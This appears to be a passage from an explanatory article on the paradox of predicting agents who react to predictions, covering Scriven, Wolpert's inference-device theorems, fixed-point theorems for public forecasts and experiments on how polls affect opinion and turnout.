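The argument doesn't require a human chooser either. Scriven adds that even a prediction in astronomy can defeat itself, since predicting that a comet will return on a certain date could lead people to intercept and destroy it.

### Lewis and Richardson's hidden premise

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the argument depends on an unstated assumption. Scriven's chooser, whom they call the avoider, has to finish duplicating the predictor's calculation. The predictor must also have enough computing power to finish, or its failure shows only that this particular predictor was too weak. But the more calculation either one does, the more the other must do, because the predictor has to foresee what the avoider will do and the avoider has to duplicate the predictor's calculation.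 Scriven needs what they call the Compatibility Premise, that some pair of amounts of computing power would let both finish against each other.

Two charts show the amount of computation available to the avoider on the horizontal axis and to the predictor on the vertical axis. In each, one curve marks where the predictor has just enough to finish, and another marks where the avoider does. In the first chart, the regions where each can finish overlap at the upper right, so both finish if each has enough computation. In the second, the regions never overlap, so at least one of the two always runs out before finishing.

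Two invented rules show how this can happen:

| | Steps the predictor needs | Steps the avoider needs | Can both finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise true | 100, plus half of the avoider's steps | 100, plus half of the predictor's steps | Yes, with 200 steps each |
| Premise false | One more than the avoider has | One more than the predictor has | No |

Under the second rule, a predictor with 1,000 steps loses to an avoider with 1,001, which loses in turn to a predictor with 1,002. If the predictor finishes and the avoider doesn't, the avoider never obtains the prediction, so the predictor succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, its answer is a guess rather than a prediction.

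Scriven's conclusion therefore depends on the order of two phrases. Under both rules, *for every predictor there is some avoider* whom that predictor cannot predict. Scriven wanted to show that *there is some avoider* whom no predictor can predict, but this does not follow. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Under the second rule, for every avoider there is also some predictor who succeeds, so no avoider is unpredictable in principle.

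The step is easy to miss in ordinary language because the sentence "both can do enough calculation to finish" is ambiguous. It may mean that each can finish against any given opponent, or that the two can finish against each other. Scriven needs the second meaning, but Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that the sentence is true in that sense. They compare the problem to an arms race, in which there may or may not be levels of armament that would make both countries feel secure.

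Scriven might instead set no limit on the avoider, so that the avoider can put off choosing until the calculation is done. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then be unlimited too. If either finished, the other would eventually finish as well, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and the argument requires a calculation that goes on forever. They deny that such a calculation is possible even in principle.

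Rummens and Cuypers think that this concern with computing speed misses the point. A predictor who beats the avoider by waiting until it has no time to react has hardly made a prediction. They therefore require the prediction to be made at a fixed time, well before the action, and assume that the avoider learns of it. Any avoider who has time to react can then do the opposite.

This is a good answer for predictions that the avoider sees. The lamp only responds to a signal from the screen and doesn't duplicate any calculation, so one lamp can defeat every predictor that has to use the screen, which is the strong claim Scriven wanted. Lewis and Richardson would agree, since they accept that an avoider can defeat an announced prediction. Their reply applies to predictions that the avoider has to work out. For those, Rummens and Cuypers fall back on the weaker claim that every predictor has some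 avoider it cannot predict, which is still enough to show that no embedded predictor can foresee everything.

### Keeping the prediction secret

Cutting the wire between the screen and the lamp removes the paradox. If the lamp stays dark when it receives no signal, the computer can predict OFF and be right. Keeping the forecast private works against any contrarian device whose only source of information is the announcement.

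It is hard to use a prediction and keep it secret. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who reads a driver's terrible record and refuses to insure the car. The agent never states a prediction, but the driver can infer from the refusal that the agent expects another accident, and may then drive more carefully. In a contest such as a war, when one side acts on a prediction, the opponent learns that the prediction exists. Scriven advises a side that can predict its enemy to wait to use this ability until it can gain a great deal at once, because the enemy will probably change its methods afterwards.

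Keeping a prediction secret from an opponent who can calculate works only while the opponent lacks some of the predictor's data or methods, or the computing power to use them. An avoider who fears being outcalculated can also choose at random, which limits the predictor to guessing. But this makes the avoider no harder to predict than a roulette wheel, and it differs from copying a prediction and defying it.

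### The prediction as an event in the world

Rummens and Cuypers trace the paradox to the fact that an embedded predictor's output is a physical event. Let U₀ be the state of a deterministic universe at the start, P the prediction shown on the screen and A what the lamp does. The laws fix both, so there are functions g and h for which:

- P = g(U₀)
- A = h(U₀)

These two equations already determine P and A. For the prediction to be correct, a third equation, P = A, must also hold, and three equations in two unknowns may have no solution. With the contrarian lamp, A is the opposite of P, so P would have to be its own opposite, which is impossible.

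For an external predictor, the third equation becomes P* = A. The prediction P* isn't an event in the universe, so it is a new unknown that can take whatever value A has. A lamp can't be wired to defy such a predictor, because the only way to learn P* is to learn what the lamp will do. The lamp would have to do the opposite of what it does.

The equations also show that Scriven claimed too much, because the complete data about the world do imply what the chooser will do, and an external predictor could derive it. The embedded predictor fails because its deriving an answer, or the chooser's knowledge that it does so, helps cause the choice. When the chooser works out the prediction without hearing it, no signal passes between predictor and chooser afterwards, but the prediction and the choice still share earlier causes.

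This diagnosis applies to both the lamp and Scriven's chooser, but it doesn't imply that prediction always fails. A lamp can respond to a screen that shows one of two words in only four ways: it can always be on, always be off, do what the screen shows, or do the opposite. At least one display is correct in each of the first three cases, but neither is correct in the fourth.

### Turing's halting problem

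The halting problem is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program would stop on a given input. We could then use H to write a program C, which takes the text of any program p and runs H to predict whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. C runs forever if H predicts that p would stop, and stops if H predicts that p would run forever. When C receives its own text, H must predict what C will do, and C does the opposite. H's prediction is wrong in either case, so no such program exists.

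C is a contrarian device, and H corresponds to the screen. But C contains a copy of H, so it needs no wire to H and can compute the prediction itself, as Scriven's chooser does. Dorst points out the similarity in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* and notes that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers thinks it is relevant to resolving the paradox.

The halting problem fits one form of the paradox very well. When Lewis and Richardson set an unlimited predictor against an unlimited avoider, each waits for a result from the other and neither stops. A predictor that could detect this in advance might at least give up. But a table with two rows completely describes the lamp with its screen, and even the computer can work out what will follow from its default display, so undecidability can't be the source of every such case. Undecidability also requires a task without a time limit. If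 the program must stop within a known number of steps, one can always run it and see, though the answer may come too late, as the time hierarchy theorem implies.

### Does the paradox say anything about the laws of nature?

Some philosophers use the paradox to draw conclusions about physics. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, starts from a box that receives a prediction of which of its two lights, red or green, will flash, and then flashes the other. Newton's laws clearly permit such a box. If they also permitted a predictor within the world that knew the world's whole state at some past time, that predictor would have enough information to fix the future, and could feed it to a box designed to prevent that future. Ismael compares this to stories in which a time traveller sets out to kill a grandfather in his youth,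 where something would always have to go wrong without the local laws explaining why.

Her solution is that no embedded predictor ever has the whole state. In Newton's physics, no list of past events, however long, determines the next moment, because an unlisted object could exert a force. The predictor would need to know that the list is complete, and no collection of observations includes that fact. In relativity, influences travel no faster than light, so the region that could affect the box when it flashes is always larger than the region that could have affected the predictor earlier, when it had to give its answer.

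Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to know its list is complete, because it could guess and be right. He also imagines a universe like the Game of Life, with a finite grid and clearly marked edges. An inhabitant could explore all of it and work out a complete past state. The box would defeat that inhabitant's prediction too, so Ismael's explanation doesn't cover every case.

Dorst prefers an answer that Ismael had given earlier, based on Humeanism, a view of natural laws named after the philosopher David Hume. On this view, laws summarise everything that ever happens rather than making it happen. If a predictor relies on a supposed law and the box then falsifies its prediction, that event is part of the history that the true laws summarise, so the supposed law was never a correct summary. On the opposing view, the laws are already there when the predictor makes its calculation,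 and Dorst thinks this leaves unexplained why the predictor must get them wrong. His answer works only if the future doesn't yet exist, and physicists and philosophers disagree about that.

The default display casts doubt on whether there is a mystery. The computer may have the right laws and data and correctly work out that the lamp will light. It fails only if it must also show that result to the lamp beforehand. Dorst concedes that there may be nothing to explain beyond the logical impossibility of doing both. The paradox is therefore weak evidence for any particular view of natural law.

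### Wolpert's inference devices

Scriven's argument needs an opponent, but Wolpert's more general result does without one. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, gives a definition broad enough to cover anything that predicts, observes or remembers. It has three ingredients:

- U is the set of possible histories of the universe. Each history u covers all of time.
- X(u) is the device's setup in history u: how someone has programmed it, what data it has and which question it is to answer.
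- Y(u) is the device's answer in history u, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.

An *inference device* is the pair of functions (X, Y). Both are functions of the universe's history because the device is part of the universe. A quantity the device might be asked about, such as tomorrow's weather, is another function of the history, Γ(u), with at least two possible values.

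The device *infers* Γ if, for each possible value of Γ, there is a setup that guarantees a correct yes-or-no answer to whether Γ has that value. The answer must be correct in every history with that setup.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories, which can be read as a tiny weather service:

| History | Setup | Answer | Weather |
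|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Yes | Sun |
| b | 2 | No | Sun |
| c | 1 | No | Rain |

Setup 1 answers "Will it be sunny?" It occurs in histories a and c, and the answer is correct in both. Setup 2 answers "Will it rain?" It occurs only in history b, where the answer is no and the sun shines. The device therefore infers the weather, though it meets Wolpert's definition rather easily because setup 2 never occurs when it rains. The definition counts a device as inferring something even if it is right by accident. This makes the impossibility results stronger, since they hold even under such a loose definition.

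No device can infer its own answer. The proof takes three lines:

1. To infer Y, the device needs a setup that correctly answers the question "Is your answer no?"
2. In any history with that setup, the answer must be yes if it is no, and no if it is yes.
3. At least one history has that setup, and in that history the answer would have to be its own opposite, which is impossible.

The question can be phrased so that it seems to be about the outside world. Suppose a Laplacean predictor in a deterministic universe must answer a question at eleven o'clock. Each possible state of the universe at eleven in which it answers yes leads, by the laws of physics, to a particular state at noon. At ten, we ask the predictor, "Will the universe at noon be outside this set of noon states?" The question mentions only noon, but the universe will be outside the set exactly when the predictor answers no. Either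 answer is therefore wrong, as with the contrarian lamp, except that the laws of physics rather than a wire connect the answer to the outcome.

Wolpert calls this the first of two "demon theorems", after Laplace's demon. It would hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum chance, and even for machines that could solve the halting problem. It also applies when the answer comes after the event, or when someone has stored the correct answer in the device's memory, because the device's final yes or no would still contradict itself. Adding a second predictor to handle the questions that defeat the first would not help, because two predictors that work together form a single larger device with unanswerable questions of its own.

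### Two devices that try to predict each other

A separate device may be able to infer what the first one cannot, as the visitor who watches the screen can predict the lamp. But by Wolpert's second theorem, two devices cannot each infer the other if they are *distinguishable*, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

Suppose the two devices, Alice and Bob, could each infer the other's answer. Then Bob has a setup that correctly answers "Will Alice say yes?", which makes his answer the same as hers. Alice has a setup that correctly answers "Will Bob say no?", which makes her answer the opposite of his. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history, their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

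The theorem rules out only mutual inference, so either Alice or Bob may still infer the other. If Alice always answers first and Bob hears her, he can be right every time. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Wolpert also finds that three devices can infer one another in a circle, even if each pair is distinguishable, provided that the three setups are not all independent. If each device can be set to either match or reverse the next one's answer, the circle is consistent only when zero or two devices are set to reverse.

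### Predictions that are only usually right

Real forecasters are satisfied with being right most of the time. Wolpert measures how accurately one device can answer two questions about another: "Will it say yes?" and "Will it say no?" For each question, he chooses the best setup and subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, then averages the two results. An accuracy of 1 means the device is always right, and 0 means it is right half the time on average.

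Suppose each device has two setups, which are equally likely and statistically independent of the other device's. Wolpert proves that the two accuracies multiplied together cannot exceed 1/4. The proof works with the chance that the two answers agree under each combination of setups. Write p₁₂, for example, for the chance of agreement when Alice has her first setup and Bob has his second. Then:

- Alice's accuracy is half the size of (p₁₁ + p₁₂) − (p₂₁ + p₂₂).
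- Bob's accuracy is half the size of (p₁₁ + p₂₁) − (p₁₂ + p₂₂).

These add up to the size of p₁₁ − p₂₂ or the size of p₁₂ − p₂₁, whichever is larger. Neither can exceed 1, because every p is a probability. So the two accuracies add up to at most 1, and if Alice is always right, Bob's accuracy is 0. The product of the accuracies is therefore at most 1/4. It reaches 1/4 when both accuracies are 1/2, which means that each device is right 75 percent of the time. In one such case, each device answers one of its questions perfectly and does no better than chance on the other.

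Wolpert compares this bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be fixed. The two are alike only in mathematical form. The figure of 1/4 depends on the setups being equally likely. If each device has one setup that occurs 90 percent of the time, the product can reach 0.81 under Wolpert's general formula, with each device's accuracy at 0.9. The devices are then right 95 percent of the time on average over the two questions, because the contradictory combination is rare.

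### What the theorems rule out

The demon theorems assume almost nothing about the universe, so no discovery in physics or advance in computing will overturn them. For the same reason, they imply little about any particular subject. The first theorem shows that every device has some question it cannot always answer correctly, but the question its proof constructs is about the device's own answer. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, one can define a device that infers it, though an actual universe might not contain such a device.

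The result depends partly on the requirement that a device answer every yes-or-no question about a quantity. If a lamp always does what the screen shows, a computer free to display ON or OFF can predict it perfectly, since either display will come true. But under Wolpert's definition, the computer must also answer "Will the lamp be off?" If the lamp turns on when the answer is yes and stays off when it is no, the answer is always wrong. The definition therefore treats this lamp as no more predictable than one that does the opposite of what the screen shows. Wolpert defends the requirement by arguing that anyone who really knows something can answer questions about it in either form, and he acknowledges that many of the results depend on this requirement.

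A weather service whose forecast has no effect on the clouds can avoid the contradiction, because whether it rains at noon doesn't depend on what the service predicts. The limits on its forecast come from data, chaos and faulty models. Ismael likewise thinks a predictor can almost ignore its own influence on New Zealand's tides, but that such influence is very disruptive in social life, where people act on what they think others expect of them.

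An election forecast affects voters, but as a group they seldom behave like the lamp, which would mean defeating whichever candidate the forecast named as the winner. Usually a forecast changes some votes but not most. Wolpert rejects the general claim that a prediction can't account for the effect of its being known, and notes that engineers who design self-adjusting control systems routinely account for such effects.

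## When a published forecast can still come true

Any forecast shown to the contrarian lamp will be wrong, but voters, drivers and savers rarely do the exact opposite of what they read. They shift somewhat towards or away from a forecast, and a forecaster who knows how they shift can try to allow for it. Since the 1920s, economists, sociologists and philosophers have disagreed about whether a forecast can stay correct after people react to it, and whether anyone could find such a forecast.

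### Holmes, Moriarty and a solvent bank

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), his reason was that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome. Morgenstern thought the problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

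He illustrated it with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty. He expects Moriarty to hire a faster train and wait for him at Dover, so he gets off at a station on the way, and in the story this works. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at the same station. Holmes should then have stayed on the train, which Moriarty might also have foreseen. A forecaster who corrects a forecast for the public's reaction, then for the reaction to the corrected forecast, seems to face a similarly endless series of corrections.

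In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described how a false forecast can come true because people act on it. He gives the example of an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent until a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money before others do, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton notes that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. He also mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which fails because it changes people's behaviour.

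Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at first. The initial error is hard to detect afterwards because the prophet can point to events as proof. In one of his real cases, American trade unions excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. This left many of these workers with few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes. As evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), other writers have since rediscovered or renamed the idea, including Karl Popper, who called it the "Oedipus effect".

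### The 1954 theorem

Two 1954 papers offered an answer to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied elections. They asked whether a public forecast can be correct even when people's reactions to it change what happens.

In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, producers decide how much to supply based on the price they expect, and a published forecast affects that expectation. Simon considered that polls might produce a *bandwagon effect*, in which voters move towards the leading candidate, or an *underdog effect*, in which they move towards the trailing one.

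Each case has a *reaction function*, R, which gives the outcome for every forecast that might be published. If the forecaster publishes P, the outcome is R(P). The forecast is correct if R(P) = P, and such a forecast is called a *fixed point*. The theorem states that at least one exists if two conditions hold:

- The forecast and the outcome both lie in the same bounded range, such as 0 to 100 percent.
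- R is continuous, so that a very small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

This can be proved with a drawing of a square that has the forecast along the bottom edge and the outcome up the left edge, both running from 0 to 100 percent. The forecast equals the outcome on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. R is a curve from the left edge to the right. It must start on or above the diagonal, because no outcome is below 0, and end on or below it, because no outcome is above 100. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

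This is the one-dimensional case of a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, which also applies to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as growth, inflation and unemployment.

The theorem shows why the argument from Holmes and Moriarty doesn't hold in general. The series of reactions may be endless, but the forecaster doesn't have to follow it, because a forecast at a fixed point needs no further correction. Holmes and Moriarty have no such point because Holmes always wants to be where Moriarty doesn't expect him.

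*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) stresses that the two papers showed only that a correct public forecast is possible. Economists nevertheless built a great deal on them. In 1961 John Muth proposed the theory of rational expectations, which assumes that people's expectations agree with the predictions of the economist's own model. Modigliani and Simon, whose proofs helped inspire the theory, both viewed it negatively.

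### An election with an underdog effect

Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Once a pollster publishes a forecast P, the candidate's share becomes

R(P) = 0.52 − 0.3 × (P − 0.5).

The candidate loses 0.3 points for each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50, perhaps because some supporters stay at home. The 0.3 is invented, and measuring real reactions is much harder than doing this arithmetic.

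If the pollster publishes the private forecast of 52 percent, the result is 51.4 percent. To find a correct public forecast, the pollster sets R(P) equal to P:

1. P = 0.52 − 0.3 × (P − 0.5)
2. P = 0.67 − 0.3 × P
3. P = 0.67 / 1.3, which is about 0.5154

A correct forecast can still harm a candidate. If the pollster publishes 51.54 percent, the candidate gets 51.54 percent, which is almost half a point less than the candidate would have received without the forecast.

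The pollster can also reach this figure by repeated correction. Publishing 52 gives 51.4, publishing 51.4 gives 51.58, and publishing 51.58 gives 51.53. Each error is 0.3 times the size of the one before and in the opposite direction, so the errors soon become negligible. More generally, if the slope of the reaction function is always smaller in size than some number below 1, there is exactly one fixed point and repeated correction leads to it. Stefan Banach proved this result, which is more useful to a forecaster than Brouwer's theorem because it provides a method for finding the fixed point.

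### Corrections that overshoot

Now suppose voters react five times as strongly, so that each point above 50 costs the candidate 1.5 points. The correct forecast is then 50.8 percent, but repeated correction moves away from it:

| Round | Forecast, weak reaction | Result | Forecast, strong reaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.00 | 51.40 | 52.00 | 49.00 |
| 2 | 51.40 | 51.58 | 49.00 | 53.50 |
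| 3 | 51.58 | 51.53 | 53.50 | 46.75 |
| 4 | 51.53 | 51.54 | 46.75 | 56.88 |

A correct public forecast can exist even when the corrections don't converge. The forecast of 50.8 is just as correct as 51.54 was, and a pollster who knows the formula can calculate it directly. But an unstable fixed point is hard to find by trial and error, and a small error in calculating it produces a larger error in the forecast. If the pollster publishes 51 instead of 50.8, the result is 50.5, so a calculation error of 0.2 makes the forecast wrong by 0.5.

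It can help to make smaller corrections, so the pollster could move each forecast only a quarter of the way towards the last result instead of adopting that result as the next forecast. From 52, this gives 51.25, then 50.97, then 50.86. The method works here because the reaction pushes the result to the opposite side of the fixed point from the forecast. It fails when a reaction exaggerates any error in the same direction, as can happen with bank runs.

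### Several correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9).

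The second part is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 percent would be correct once published. The newspaper can therefore honestly publish a forecast that leads to the bank probably surviving or one that leads to it probably failing, and accuracy alone gives it no reason to prefer either.

The forecast of 60 percent is unstable. If the newspaper starts at 50 percent and keeps correcting its forecast, it publishes 47.6, then 44.6, then 41.0, and eventually approaches 10. If it starts slightly above 60, it ends up near 90. An early error can therefore determine which forecast comes true.

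The same situation arises in models of whole economies. In the "sunspot" equilibria that economists studied in the 1980s, an event with no economic importance can affect prices only because everyone expects it to. In such cases, a forecaster who knows the reaction function completely still can't predict the outcome from it alone, because the outcome also depends on which forecast people believe.

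### Reactions that jump

The proof with the pencil fails if the curve can jump. Suppose a minor candidate will withdraw and support the main opponent if the forecast gives the leading candidate more than 52 percent. The leading candidate gets 51 percent if that happens and 53 percent otherwise. Every forecast up to 52 percent is then too low, and every forecast above 52 percent is too high, so none is correct.

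The pollster can still come within one point by forecasting 52. If a reaction function is continuous except for one jump, some forecast comes within about half the size of the jump. Only a downward jump, in which a slightly higher forecast causes a much lower outcome, can rule out every correct forecast. A sudden bandwagon effect always leaves at least one, because a curve that starts above the diagonal cannot get below it by jumping upwards.

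The largest possible jump occurs in an example from Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. A forecaster publishes the probability F that an epidemic will produce many cases. Officials order social distancing only if F is above one half, and distancing always prevents the epidemic:

- If F is one half or less, officials do nothing and many cases follow. The correct probability would have been 1.
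- If F is more than one half, officials act and few cases follow. The correct probability would have been 0.

No value of F is correct, and the best available forecast, one half, is wrong by 50 percentage points. Yet the forecast is meant to warn officials so that they act. Boeken and colleagues instead propose a conditional forecast, with one prediction for if officials act and another for if they don't.

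A less abrupt policy would also make a correct forecast possible. Suppose officials become gradually more likely to act as F rises, so that the chance of distancing equals F. The chance of many cases is then 1 − F, so the forecast is correct when F = 0.5. But that forecast gives a hospital little help in deciding how many beds to prepare.

### The dispute over continuity

The theorem mattered to philosophers as well as pollsters. According to *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*, opponents of the idea that all sciences share one method had cited self-defeating predictions as a fundamental difference between social science and physics. Simon's proof seemed to remove that difference, and the article attempts to refute the proof.

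The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, and the cosmologist John Barrow took the same view in his book *Impossibility*. A reviewer, Steven Durlauf, wrote that this objection missed the point about self-consistent prediction. Barrow replied in a published letter, *In short* (1998), that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

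They are right about the mathematics. Suppose the pollster and the newspapers in the election with the weak underdog effect round everything to whole percentages. A forecast of 52 produces a result of 51.4, which the newspapers report as 51. A forecast of 51 produces 51.7, which they report as 52. No other whole number works, so rounding has eliminated the correct forecast.

But rounding introduces an error of only one unit, and counting individual votes would make that unit tiny. The objection is therefore much stronger for decisions by one person or committee than for elections with millions of voters. Even a single yes-or-no decision can have a correct public forecast if the forecast is a probability and the decision-maker's chance of saying yes changes smoothly with the forecast.

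Aubert also argued that mathematics alone cannot establish facts, even facts about what is possible, and that the proof was unnecessary because public election forecasts had already been correct. Simon's theorem does depend on the factual premise that the reaction to a forecast is continuous, which no theorem can establish. But the earlier successes don't make the proof redundant, because voters may have ignored those forecasts. In that case, their success doesn't show that a forecast can be correct when voters react to it.

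Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, criticised the theorem on social-psychological grounds. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites him among writers who think that continuous reaction functions conflict with what we know about social life, and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Simon (1997) returned to the question two years later in the same journal, in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. The disagreement is about how people react. Thresholds are common in politics and law, as in the epidemic example, but a large population with many different thresholds may react smoothly as a whole.

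Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, identified a more serious difficulty in theoretical markets where traders face uncertainty and learn from a public forecast. He found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Information can cause such a failure. Suppose a forecaster knows whether the harvest will be good or bad, but traders don't. If the forecaster publishes different prices for good and bad years, traders can work out which kind of year it is, and their trading makes the price the same in both. If the forecaster publishes the same price for both, traders learn nothing and the prices turn out different. Either way, the forecast is wrong. Even a tiny difference between the two forecasts reveals the harvest, so the traders' reaction jumps as soon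 as the forecasts differ, even though no individual trader behaves strangely.

### When the forecaster doesn't know the reaction

A correct forecast is of little use if nobody can identify it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far producers will believe the forecast. If their trust changes, the correct figure changes too.

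Correcting a forecast for people's reaction to it can produce a larger error than ignoring the reaction, particularly if the forecaster gets its direction wrong. In the election, a pollster who corrects for an underdog effect that doesn't exist will publish 51.54 percent, and the result will be 52. If voters instead favour the leader, gaining the candidate 0.3 points for each point the published forecast is above 50, the result will be 52.46. The pollster then misses by 0.92 points, but would have missed by only 0.6 by publishing the uncorrected 52.

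Errors can also persist. Palacio-Vera describes how Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work in 1964, using a farming model in which the price expected this season affects how much reaches the market. Under suitable conditions, a perfect public forecast lets the price settle after a series of shrinking swings, but with an imperfect forecast the price never reaches equilibrium.

Palacio-Vera's own model allows people to learn from their mistakes. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who choose between two routes are hermits because they want to avoid traffic. Depositors who hear rumours about their bank are trackers.

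In a simple version with only hermits, the share of drivers on route A is always 100 percent minus the share they expected. If they expect 70 percent, only 30 percent take it, and if they always expect the previous morning's share, traffic then swings between 30 and 70 percent forever. If they instead adjust their expectation by only 80 percent of their last error, it moves from 70 to 38, 57 and 46 percent, and gradually approaches 50. A forecaster who announces 50 percent will eventually be right, even if drivers only partly believe the announcement and the forecaster doesn't know how much they believe it. The forecast may be wrong for the first few mornings, however, because it predicts where traffic will settle.

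When everyone is a tracker, any forecast they all fully believe comes true, so a forecaster can make a correct public forecast even when they could not have made a correct private one. A forecast that people only partly believe can be wrong. In one of Palacio-Vera's examples, a forecaster announces that seven eighths of people will cooperate, knowing that the real share will be half the announced share. The public forecast is wrong, but the forecaster can correctly predict seven sixteenths in private.

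Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is making a correct private forecast. Palacio-Vera finds this true only where a significant share of people are hermits. Among trackers, the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters need neither continuity nor knowledge of the reaction function if they accept a weaker standard and choose forecasts partly at random. Under this standard, called *calibration*, events given a 30 percent chance, for example, should happen about 30 percent of the time. The forecaster publishes a series of forecasts, observes the outcomes and uses an algorithm that keeps the accumulated errors small. For each later forecast, the forecaster randomly picks one of the rules used during that series. The remaining error shrinks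 roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times as many observations.

In the epidemic example, a forecaster could choose at random to announce 50 percent before half of all outbreaks and 51 percent before the rest. Officials would act only on 51 percent, so case numbers would be high after about half of the announcements, roughly as forecast. But checking the two figures separately would show that case numbers were always high after 50 percent and never after 51 percent. One algorithm that Perdomo uses therefore guarantees calibration only under tests that change continuously with the forecast, and such tests treat 50 and 51 percent almost alike.

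A calibrated forecast can also be very uninformative. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass a demanding set of calibration tests without explaining any of the variation in outcomes, even when other forecasts would have made the outcomes much easier to predict by changing people's behaviour.

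## How much forecasts have changed what they forecast

How strongly people react to forecasts is hard to measure. If a poll gives a candidate 52 percent and the candidate gets 51, nobody can rerun the election without the poll to see whether it changed the result. Comparing different elections only partly solves this problem. Turnout tends to be higher when polls show a close race, but Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) point out in *One in a Million* that close races also attract more campaign spending, news coverage and visits from candidates.

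Researchers therefore look for forecasts that varied at random or by accident. In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson gave the children at one school a test and told the teachers that it had identified certain pupils as about to "bloom" intellectually. In fact, they had chosen those pupils, about 20 percent of the children, at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained significantly more IQ points than the rest. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) uses this as its standard example of a prediction that makes itself true, but also cites a later review that warns against overstating such effects.

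### Polls and opinions

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies: fewer troops in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements and public financing of elections. Later in the survey, they told each person that polls put support for the policy at a randomly chosen figure between 20 and 80 percent, and asked again. People who saw 80 percent ended up about 8 points more favourable than people who saw 20 percent. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, an issue that did not divide the parties and on which more people were undecided. For each of the other two policies, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

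Rothschild and Malhotra conclude that polls can set off cascades, in which a majority keeps growing because polls report it, but their figures suggest that a cascade would soon stop. If a 60-point difference in the poll moves opinion by 8 points, the slope of the reaction is about 0.14. A poll that overstated support by 10 points would then raise real support by 1.4 points, and an accurate poll that reported this increase would add only another 0.2. Even for free trade, the slope is only about 0.23. People answered right after seeing the figure, so the lasting effect of one poll may be smaller, although people see many polls outside a survey.

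LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018) describes an experiment that looked for such cascades by showing some respondents how others had answered. Opinions were similar whether or not people saw the poll results. But on vaccination, people who changed their view of what others thought also tended to move towards the majority opinion.

In an early version of their experiment, Rothschild and Malhotra also told some people the probability that a policy would pass. This had no effect on their opinion of the policy.

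### Probabilities and turnout

A probability might still affect whether people vote. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) first tested how 4,151 people understood forecasts of an imaginary Senate race. A candidate with 55 percent of the vote in the polls had an 87 percent chance of winning. People shown the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote, while those shown the chance of winning expected a landslide of 64.6 percent.

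They then had 1,171 people play a voting game for five rounds. Each player started with $15 and was randomly assigned to one of two teams. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't, and voting for their team cost $1. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw an invented vote share and an invented probability of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percent when the probability was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 percent when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect.

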